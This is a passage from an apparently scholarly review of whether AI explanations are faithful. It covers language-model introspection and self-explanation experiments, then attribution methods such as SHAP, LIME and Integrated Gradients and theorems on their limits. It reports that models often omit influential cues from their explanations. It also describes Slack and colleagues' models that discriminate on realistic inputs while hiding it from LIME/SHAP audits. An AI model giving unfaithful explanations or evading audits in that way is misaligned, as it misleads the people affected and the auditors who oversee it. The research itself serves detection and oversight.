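The models' own explanations were better than an outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. The differences are statistically clear but small. Outside explanations gave 88% to 95% of the gain that self-explanations did, so most of a self-explanation's value seems to come from reasonably describing how any capable model would judge the case.

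The remainder could be a sign of privileged access, the hypothesis that a model can describe itself better than an equally capable outside model can. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the more mundane possibility that models trained on different data each have an edge in predicting themselves without any introspection. A model whose training text stressed cholesterol might, because of that text, both weigh cholesterol heavily in its decisions and cite it in its explanations. Its explanation would then be more accurate than an outside model's without drawing on the decision itself.

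### Privileged access

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested privileged access by asking models about answers they had not yet given. One question gives the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply.

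The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number and kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. On datasets held out from training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour and Llama scored 36.6%, so the advantage in self-prediction did not depend on which model was more capable. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

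Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on another model's answers to change its behaviour, without training it on any description of the change. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This makes it harder to argue that the model had only memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out the start of its answer and then derives the requested property from it. That would count as self-knowledge, but only of what the model will do, not why. This mechanism would also explain why models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

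The advantage disappeared on the question that matters most for unmentioned cues, which is whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama learned to predict this with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o learned to predict it with 76.5% accuracy.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a patient who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever has not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

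They applied the definition to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a "factual" one, whatever the true setting. Their judgements were no better than chance and no better than those of other models that read the same sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) interprets the reports as responses to surface cues that anyone can use.

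The failure on temperature, however, is only weak evidence about whether models can explain their decisions, because temperature is an unusually hard test. The software applies it to the network's output scores after the network has computed them, so the model can detect it only through the words that result. But the network itself computes a loan decision, and a later explanation could in principle draw on that computation.

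Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar weakness in experiments that had seemed to show that models can access their own activations. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, and the model had learned from examples to predict each sentence's group. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, and these predicted the group at least as well as the model did. When Singh and colleagues used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always naming the larger group. The model had probably been classifying the sentences themselves, which didn't require access to its activations.

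Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for strong introspection, which requires the model to represent its own states as states. A sentiment classifier uses its activations, but nobody says it introspects on them. An explanation can be faithful without this ability, because it only has to depend on the states that produced the decision.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models on a benchmark designed to rule out inference from outside the model, but success did not transfer easily between models or tasks. The case for privileged access is thus fairly good for simple facts about a model's own short answers but much weaker for the causes of a decision.

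### Decision rules that researchers trained in

If nobody knows the true reasons for a decision, comparing models cannot show whether an explanation of it is correct. Some researchers have therefore chosen a rule and trained models to follow it.

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify strings of words by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". GPT-3 learned ten rules well enough to classify over 90% of inputs correctly, including inputs altered to cause errors, but it could not state any of the rules in its own words. Even after further training on correct explanations, it never stated seven of the ten correctly. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three rules it followed best, but its prompt contained labelled examples from which an outside reader could also have inferred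 the rule.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed that shortcut and used rules that common sense could not supply. They invented 100 decisions, each made on behalf of a different character, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

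score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Here *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale and *w* is its weight. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area scores 72 − 20 = 52. A condo with 0.5 for height and 0.9 for area scores 40 − 36 = 4, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with higher ceilings.

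Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used a fresh set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, where the models could not see those choices, the researchers asked how heavily the models weighed each attribute.

| Correlation with the weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
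|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy, because the original models' correlations were near zero. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reported weights then account for about 29% of the variation in the weights used. The researchers used correct reports for half the characters in the further training and tested the models on the other half, so the improvement did not come from memorised answers. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in studies of people is about 0.80.

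The training also helped with new characters whose preferences nobody had trained in. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result matters more for practical use, because developers do not choose most of the rules that a model follows. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could use common sense to help guess preferences that are not random.

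Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on choices might have separately taught the models to choose in a certain way and to describe themselves as choosing that way. The same doubt applies to earlier work by Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this result requires privileged access, but the models could also have learned the self-description along with the habit.

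Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and tracked the reports during training. At an early checkpoint, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the chosen weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included a report. Smaller models learned to choose almost as well, but their reports stayed poor. So a model can follow a simple rule, one that can be stated in five ordinary words and five numbers, without being able to report it.

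Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that the model with accurate reports depended on preference information about five or six layers earlier than the model with inaccurate ones. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, its reports improved markedly. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the information early enough for its existing language machinery to use. If this is right, models leave some information out of their self-explanations because they cannot access it, and asking more insistently will not fix those omissions.

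Finally, they measured which trained components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two sets, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. The two groups' scores overlapped, so an individual model's score can't establish that its reports are accurate. The measure also doesn't rule out a model whose reports are accurate but come from a mechanism unrelated to its choices.

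Developers can add training that ties a model's explanations to its behaviour, which ordinary training does not do. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts a factor into a prompt, checks whether the decision changes, and trains the model to mention the factor if and only if the decision changed. *Self-CTRL* proposes scoring explanations by how well an outside judge can use them to predict the model's behaviour. Other researchers fine-tune models to describe their own activations. Unless the habit of disclosure generalises, inserting factors can only teach a model to disclose the kinds of influence that someone thought to insert.

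### What would refute a claim of access

When an explanation omits a cue, readers cannot tell from the text whether the model used that cue in generating the explanation. Eftekharizadeh therefore sets out what evidence from inside the network would have to show.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. This made the three main models, all small and open, choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models were asked afterwards why they had chosen it, only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations gave the expert's endorsement as a reason. Eftekharizadeh then tried three ways to show that the explanations still drew on the endorsement, and paired each with a control that could refute the evidence.

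| Apparent evidence of access | Result that would undo it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Similar components chosen at random carry about as much | The signal was too weak to pass a threshold set in advance |
| Copying activations from the decision into the explanation changes the model's next-word probabilities | Activations from a run with a different cue change them equally | The changes were 0.194 and 0.189 |
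| Editing a direction in the activations that encodes the cue changes those probabilities | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels does much the same | In the strongest case, the scrambled direction produced 61–76% of the effect |

Under a rule fixed before the final test, a model passed if the cue's effect differed clearly from zero and the control reproduced less than half of it. None of the three main models passed. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the edits to the cue direction and the control direction differed in size, which could explain the result.

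A failed control invalidates the evidence for a claim but does not show that the claim is false, because the explanation might depend on the cue through a route nobody tested. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that access is "not established" in these models. Behavioural claims are easier to refute. A claim that a model has privileged access on a particular task fails if an equally able outsider with the same information predicts the model's behaviour as well as the model does. GPT-4o did this when it predicted Llama's response to hints.

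### Omissions that simulatability does not detect

An explanation can score well on simulatability and still leave out a cue that affects some decisions. Suppose debt determines most of a model's loan decisions, and a sentence about religion changes 4% of them. An explanation that cites only debt might raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 over a varied set of applications, for an NSG of 0.33. For two applications that differ only in the sentence about religion, a predictor that always guesses "same decision" is right 96% of the time. An explanation that also cited religion could therefore raise accuracy on those pairs by at most 4 percentage points, and it would barely change the average over all pairs.

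An auditor who already suspects that religion affects the decisions can test those pairs separately. Explanations that fully disclosed its role would then have a high NSG, and explanations that omitted it would have an NSG of zero. An auditor without that suspicion would miss the omission. Mayne and colleagues found that changes in race, sex or age did not make their predictors more likely to all be wrong about income decisions, and take this as a sign that models were not hiding social bias. But a feature that seldom changes a decision will seldom mislead a predictor, even if no explanation mentions it. The tests also did not vary properties outside the recorded features, such as the tone of an application.

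Simulatability is also weak evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. For example, if a model falsely claims to add by carrying the one, an observer could still use that explanation to predict every correct sum. Mayne and colleagues also studied models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. They leave open how their results would apply to a model that tries to conceal its reasons.

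## How attribution methods score the input

A model's explanation of its own decision can cite debt when religion made the difference. Attribution methods avoid this problem by ignoring the model's explanation. They apply a fixed formula to the model's outputs or gradients to give each input feature a score, so a word can score high even if the model would never mention it in an explanation. The scores are hard to interpret because the common formulas measure different things.

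Each method explains a single output number, *f*(*x*), where *x* is the input and *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i*. For a loan decision, this could be the probability of approval, or the difference between a language model's scores for "yes" and "no". Most methods also compare the input with something else, such as a black image or an average applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method depends on some choice of this kind, and that nobody can interpret a score without knowing that choice.

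### Five methods

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, which measures how fast the output would change if one feature changed by a tiny amount while the others stayed fixed. It needs no baseline, but it reflects only how the function behaves immediately around the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* alone raised the output. Similarly, if extra income stops helping above some level, a rich applicant's income gets a score of zero.

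Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to fix this. It measures how much each feature contributed to the difference between the input and a baseline *x*′, by averaging the gradient along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

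The scores depend on the baseline. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1,1), Sarpong and Commey calculate scores of ½ and ½ from the baseline (0,0), but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1,0), where only the second feature differs from the input. Each result is correct for its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image as the natural baseline for photographs. But a black pixel then gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it, which would be a serious fault in a scan where a dark patch is the sign of disease. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead.

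Shapley values measure how much the expected output changes, on average, as each feature becomes known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularised them under the name SHAP. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known, and let *d* be the number of features. The score of feature *i* is:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

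The sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. The factor before the brackets is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scores satisfy three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, absent features get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its score does not fall. An exact calculation needs 2*ᵈ* values of *v*, over a million for 20 features, so most software estimates the scores from a sample.

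The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the unknown features, and this choice can matter more than anything else in it. Suppose a model's output is simply A, and B always equals A in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. At the input (1,1), one option is to draw the unknown feature independently of the known one. Knowing B then reveals nothing about A, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. The other option is to draw only values that fit the known feature. Knowing B then reveals A, so A and B each score 0.25, even though the model ignores B. With the second option, race could get part of the credit for a prediction even if the model used only criminal history.

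Independent draws have a drawback too, because they feed the model combinations that never occur, such as A = 1 and B = 0. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with realistic draws but assumed independence to make the calculation practical. Independent draws still seem better for finding out what a model uses, as long as the model behaves sensibly on odd combinations.

LIME estimates how the output responds to the presence or absence of parts of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to fit a simple model to the complicated one near a given input. For a photograph, it divides the image into patches, greys out random sets of them and records the classifier's output each time. For text, it removes words. It then finds the weighted sum *g* of a few patches or words that minimises:

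Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*,*z*)²/*σ*²)

Here *z* is an altered input, *D* is its distance from the original, and *σ* sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The high-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The attribution exposed a cue that few people would have suspected. LIME's choice of *π* does not make this kind of fit return Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee later found one that does.

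An anchor is a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same whatever the other features are. Its precision is the probability that a random input satisfying the rule gets the same label as the original. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), *Nothing Else Matters*, a model predicts that a person earns at most $50,000, and the anchor is having no education beyond high school. Another anchor is a few patches of a zebra photograph. When those patches were placed over random images, the classifier still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time, so the prediction required neither the head nor all four legs. *MAnchors* (2025) says that the usual way to choose among rules is to take the one that covers the most inputs while very probably reaching a required precision.

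An anchor rule is easier to apply than a list of scores because it shows which other inputs it covers. But a rule with 95% precision doesn't identify the 5% of inputs it covers where it fails. Günther and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible classifiers, such an anchor adds no information beyond the prediction. Anchors for different inputs can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports such conflicts for every combination of dataset and model tested.

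### Equal scores for different functions

Even exact Shapley values can hide a large difference between two functions. Take the equal-inputs function, which outputs 1 when A and B match and 0 otherwise, and compare it with the average of A and B. Both output 1 for the input (1,1). Let the baseline be uniform, so that an unknown feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected outputs are:

| Features known | Equal inputs | Average of A and B |
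|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B = 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the equality function, learning A first leaves the expected output unchanged, and learning A after B raises it by 0.5, so A's average contribution over the two orders is 0.25. For the average function, learning A adds 0.25 in either order. By symmetry, B gets the same scores as A, so in both functions A and B have Shapley values of 0.25 each.

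Setting A to 0 lowers the output to 0 for the function that tests whether its inputs are equal, but only to 0.5 for the average. Setting both inputs to 0 leaves the equality test at 1 and lowers the average to 0. If these were loan scores, an applicant who changed both features would keep the approval under the equality test but lose it under the average. The Shapley values are correct by their definition, but the applicant cannot tell from them which function the lender uses.

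Other formulas separate this pair. The table uses 1 − A − B + 2AB for equal inputs, since gradients need values between 0 and 1:

| Method | Equal inputs | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (½,½) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Shapley values, uniform baseline | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

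Integrated Gradients and the gradient instead give the same scores to other pairs of functions. Integrated Gradients from (0,0) gives 0 and 0 to both equal inputs and a function that always outputs 1. The gradient gives 1 and 1 to both equal inputs and A + B − 1, even though at (0,0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. The anchor for equal inputs doesn't help either, because the rule "A = 1" has a precision of only 50%. The anchor therefore has to be "A = 1 and B = 1", which repeats the input.

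One remedy is to score pairs of features as well as single ones, as the Shapley–Taylor index described by Sarpong and Commey does. It gives the equal-inputs function 0 for each feature and 0.5 for the pair, and the average 0.25 for each feature and 0 for the pair, so it separates the two functions. But 1,000 features require 499,500 pair scores, and some functions depend on three or more features at once. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem with single-feature scores extends well beyond this example.

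Different methods often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only when the methods use the same baseline and other settings. They are right, but this doesn't help a refused applicant who asked for the bank's reasons and had no part in choosing the baseline.

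### Tests of faithfulness

Nobody has a list of correct scores for a large network, so researchers test attributions indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-scoring pixels first, usually by replacing them with a plain colour or a blur, and record the probability of the original label after each step. A fast fall in that probability counts as a good result. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a fast rise is good.

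Both tests feed the network images unlike any in its training data. If the probability of "dog" falls when half a photograph turns grey, the missing pixels may have been important, or the network may just respond badly to half-grey photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017, and it was one reason they argued for their method from general principles instead of test scores.

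A method can also do well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025) compared 16 methods on a standard image classifier, and Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. A likely reason is that it ranks scattered pixels highest. Removing scattered pixels quickly ruins an image, but adding a few of them to a blank background doesn't show an object.

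Sarpong and Commey recount how Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the effect of unfamiliar images by retraining. They masked the top-scoring pixels throughout the training data, trained a new model on the masked images, and checked whether its accuracy fell further than it did after random masking. Retraining makes masked images familiar, but the test now measures a different model from the one being explained. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only one, a correct attribution ranks that feature first. The new model can use the other feature without losing accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test.

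A more direct measure, called infidelity, is the average squared difference between the output change predicted by the scores and the actual change. For the input (1,1), Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.25 predict a fall of 0.25 when one feature becomes 0 and a fall of 0.5 when both do. Averaged over the three possible changes, the infidelity is 0.46 for the equal-inputs function and 0.125 for the average function, so the same scores are less faithful to the equal-inputs function. But a tester who tried only setting both features to 0 would get 0.25 for each function and miss this difference.

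Some tests compare a heat map with a box a person has drawn around the object. These measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on. Planting a cue in the training data works better. Bastings and colleagues add an artificial shortcut word, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks that word near the top. Sarpong and Commey recommend this protocol for text. It provides a known right answer, but only for cues of one or two words.

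### The 2018 and 2020 results

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checking whether the heat maps changed. A map that stays the same cannot be showing what the network learned. According to Sarpong and Commey, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients passed, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines of objects because it discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. It produced similar outlines when the weights were random. In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues retrained the network on shuffled labels.

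The check is now routine, and Zhang and Mcmillan ran it on their own method in 2025. It can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that a method is good. For example, a formula that scrambled the weights into arbitrary scores would pass, because randomizing the weights would change its scores.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could deliberately make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, such as an application with half its fields replaced by other people's values. Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on artificial ones. Since the explanations came mostly from the artificial inputs, they did not reveal the discrimination.

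The usual defence is to query the model only on realistic inputs, for instance by training a second model to fill in the missing features. Someone then has to validate the second model. For Shapley values, this defence also brings back the problem from the example where B copies A, because realistic draws give credit to features that the model ignores. An auditor who distrusts the developer therefore has to choose between scores that the developer can manipulate and scores that mix features the model uses with features that are only correlated with them. Comparing decisions on pairs of realistic applications avoids this choice.

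### Smooth maps and faithful maps

Gradient maps of image classifiers usually look like grainy noise. Many of these networks use ReLU units, which make the output a patchwork of linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. A small change to an image can therefore alter the map greatly while barely changing the prediction. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by adding random noise *ε* to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is exactly the gradient of a different function, the average of *f*(*x* + *ε*) over the noise. The map therefore describes a smoothed copy of the network. This holds only if the software keeps the signs of the gradients, which many versions drop.

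Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the cost of smoothing. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and those of its smoothed copy. Most methods never construct the copy explicitly, so the researchers estimated the gap from the amount of fine detail in the maps, which they call expected frequency. They also trained a network whose activation function was a rounded version of ReLU. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

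| Network and method | Fine detail | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ReLU, Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 |
| ReLU, Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 |
| Rounded, plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Rounded, SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers, also had the largest gap on two standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. More usefully, changing the activation function roughly halved the grain of the plain gradient without any smoothing afterwards. Much of the apparent noise in these maps is therefore a real property of ReLU networks. A developer who wants readable maps can train a network that has less of it, but this doesn't help anyone who has to explain a ReLU network already in use.

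A zero in the table can be misleading. The plain gradient has no gap by definition, because it involves no copy, but it can still miss an important feature where the function is flat. The estimate also compares only how much detail two maps contain, not where it is. If a method moved the whole highlighted area from a dog to the sofa beside it, the estimated gap would stay at about zero.

### Preserving internal activations

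Zhang and Mcmillan tested what happens when a method tries only to score well. They searched directly for the map with the best insertion score, then repeated the search with limits on how far the altered image could change the network's activations. The limits worked by blocking any step of the search that would, for example, switch on a unit that was off for the original image. These are the results for ResNet50, a common image classifier:

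| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Change in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.505 |
| Search without limits | 0.849 | 0.207 | 1.494 |
| Search that keeps inactive units off | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.415 |

The unrestricted search had by far the best insertion score, but its maps were noisy, its deletion score was poor, and it disturbed the activations most. It also produced explanations for 93–98% of black images, which contain nothing to explain, depending on the network. When inactive units were kept off, this happened in at most 0.4% of cases. The unrestricted search had apparently found patterns that produce the right label through different computations from those the network used for the original image.

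Zhang and Mcmillan conclude that an attribution should preserve the network's internal activations as well as its output. This moves attribution from purely behavioural faithfulness towards mechanistic faithfulness, and the black images are good evidence that preserving the output alone is too weak a target. They acknowledge, though, that similar activations are only a proxy. Preserving every activation does not show which ones led to the decision. The benefit also depends on the type of limit and the network. When the search protected only units that were already active, it still explained 94–95% of black images on two of the four networks. All the experiments used convolutional image classifiers, so they do not show whether the approach would work for language models.

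### Cues spread across many features

An attribution method can score only the features it is given. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they gave the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". No set of image patches can explain that decision, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

Writing style raises the same problem for loan decisions, where at least one language model favoured formal applications. Suppose a formal tone raises the probability of approval by 0.04 in a 200-word application, and the effect is spread evenly across the words. Each word then gets a score of 0.0002, while a word like "bankruptcy" might get −0.1. A reader would notice "bankruptcy" and miss the tone, and a LIME explanation limited to ten words would leave the tone out. The scores can still add up exactly to the difference from the baseline, so checking for completeness would not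 reveal the missing cue, whose effect is divided among words that nobody would think to add together.

Adding up the scores would not help with textures. A texture consists of relations between nearby pixels, such as whether they match, and the equal-inputs function is the smallest example of such a relation. A score of 0.25 for each pixel shows that both were involved but not that they had to be equal.

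In some cases it helps to score larger units, such as patches, sentences or whole paragraphs, although Sarpong and Commey warn against comparing scores across units of different sizes. They consider attribution for large language models mostly an open problem, partly because the right unit could be anything from a fragment of a word to a document. An auditor can also make tone a feature by writing a formal and an informal version of the same application. With tone and a sentence about religion as the two features, four versions of the application are enough to compute exact Shapley values for both.

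At that point, the attribution summarizes a paired-input experiment, so it too requires someone to think of the cue first and be able to change it. Nobody can yet do this for the property that reveals a patient's race in a chest X-ray. If researchers score features in the network's activations instead of the input, they don't have to name the cue in advance, but they must then find those features and work out what they represent.

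## What attribution scores prove about behaviour

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and the attribution gives income a Shapley value of −0.2. The applicant will probably conclude that a higher income would have raised the model's output. The equal-inputs function gives reason to doubt this, because it has the same scores as a function that behaves quite differently. Two groups of theorems show that the problem is general. They assume that the scores are exact, and concern what a user can safely conclude from them when the model could be any member of a large class.

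### Scores as evidence in a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a statistical test. The user sees the scores at an input *x* and chooses between two hypotheses about the output when feature *j* moves by up to *δ*, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each probability is calculated for the model on which the test does worst, because the user doesn't know which model the lender has.

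A user who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two add up to 1, as they do for any other rate of guessing, so the scores help only if some test that uses them can exceed that total.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)], the output minus the average output over the baseline.
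- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. For any complete and linear method, any input and any two local behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no test based on the scores is sure to beat guessing. The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must sometimes take values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of *x*, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour near *x* with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them the scores give the right answer.

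The proof works by building two models that differ in exactly the way the user cares about but have the same score. Take a model with one feature, income, measured from the applicant's present value, and a baseline spread evenly from −2 to 2:

| Income | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | stays at −1 | stays at 1 |
| −1 to 1 | rises from −1 to 1 | falls from 1 to −1 |
| 1 to 2 | falls from 1 to −7 | falls from −1 to −9 |

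Both models output 0 for this applicant and average −1 over the baseline, so every complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. Yet a modest raise helps the applicant in one model and hurts in the other. Changing the slope on the last stretch could give income any other score in either model. By linearity, adding functions of other features leaves the score for income unchanged, so the construction extends to models with many features.

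A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. People do draw such conclusions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. That may be true, but the values alone don't establish it.

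This theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient does not depend on the baseline. For small enough changes, the gradient gives a test with perfect specificity and sensitivity, so it works better than the more elaborate methods for very local questions.

The problem also affects models other than the worst one. One example is *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x* at *x* = 1, with a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square *m* is between ½ and 1. The slope is 2*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* exceeds ½. A complete method gives the score *a*(1 − *m*) − 1, which is positive only when *a* exceeds 1/(1 − *m*), and that threshold is greater than 2. So for every *a* between ½ and 2, the output is rising but the score is negative. If *a* follows a standard normal distribution, this happens at least 28% of the time.

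### Trained networks and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the problem on eight datasets. Five were tables, including one on credit approval, and three contained small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and chose 20 test inputs. They found the true local behaviour by moving one feature through 20 values within 10% of its range on either side. Then they checked whether they could tell from the scores which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

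SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, perhaps because networks trained on small tables are fairly simple. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. The image result counts less against the methods than it seems to, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten of them. People usually read a heat map by region, and a small change to one pixel may hardly affect the output. The tabular tasks are closer to how a lender would use the scores.

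Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. This comes with a guarantee if the model's output cannot change too fast. Suppose the output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature, and a user wants to detect any effect of at least 0.01 when ten features each rise by up to 0.05. They estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect it with over 90% probability and no false alarms. That estimate is too optimistic if the effect is largest at the edge of the range, where fewer nearby inputs reveal it. A regular grid with three values per feature avoids this problem but needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, queries. With twenty features the grid would need about 3.5 billion, so the approach suits questions about a few features.

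For a sentence about religion, which is either present or absent, this approach reduces to comparing a pair of applications.

### Explanations that narrow the possibilities

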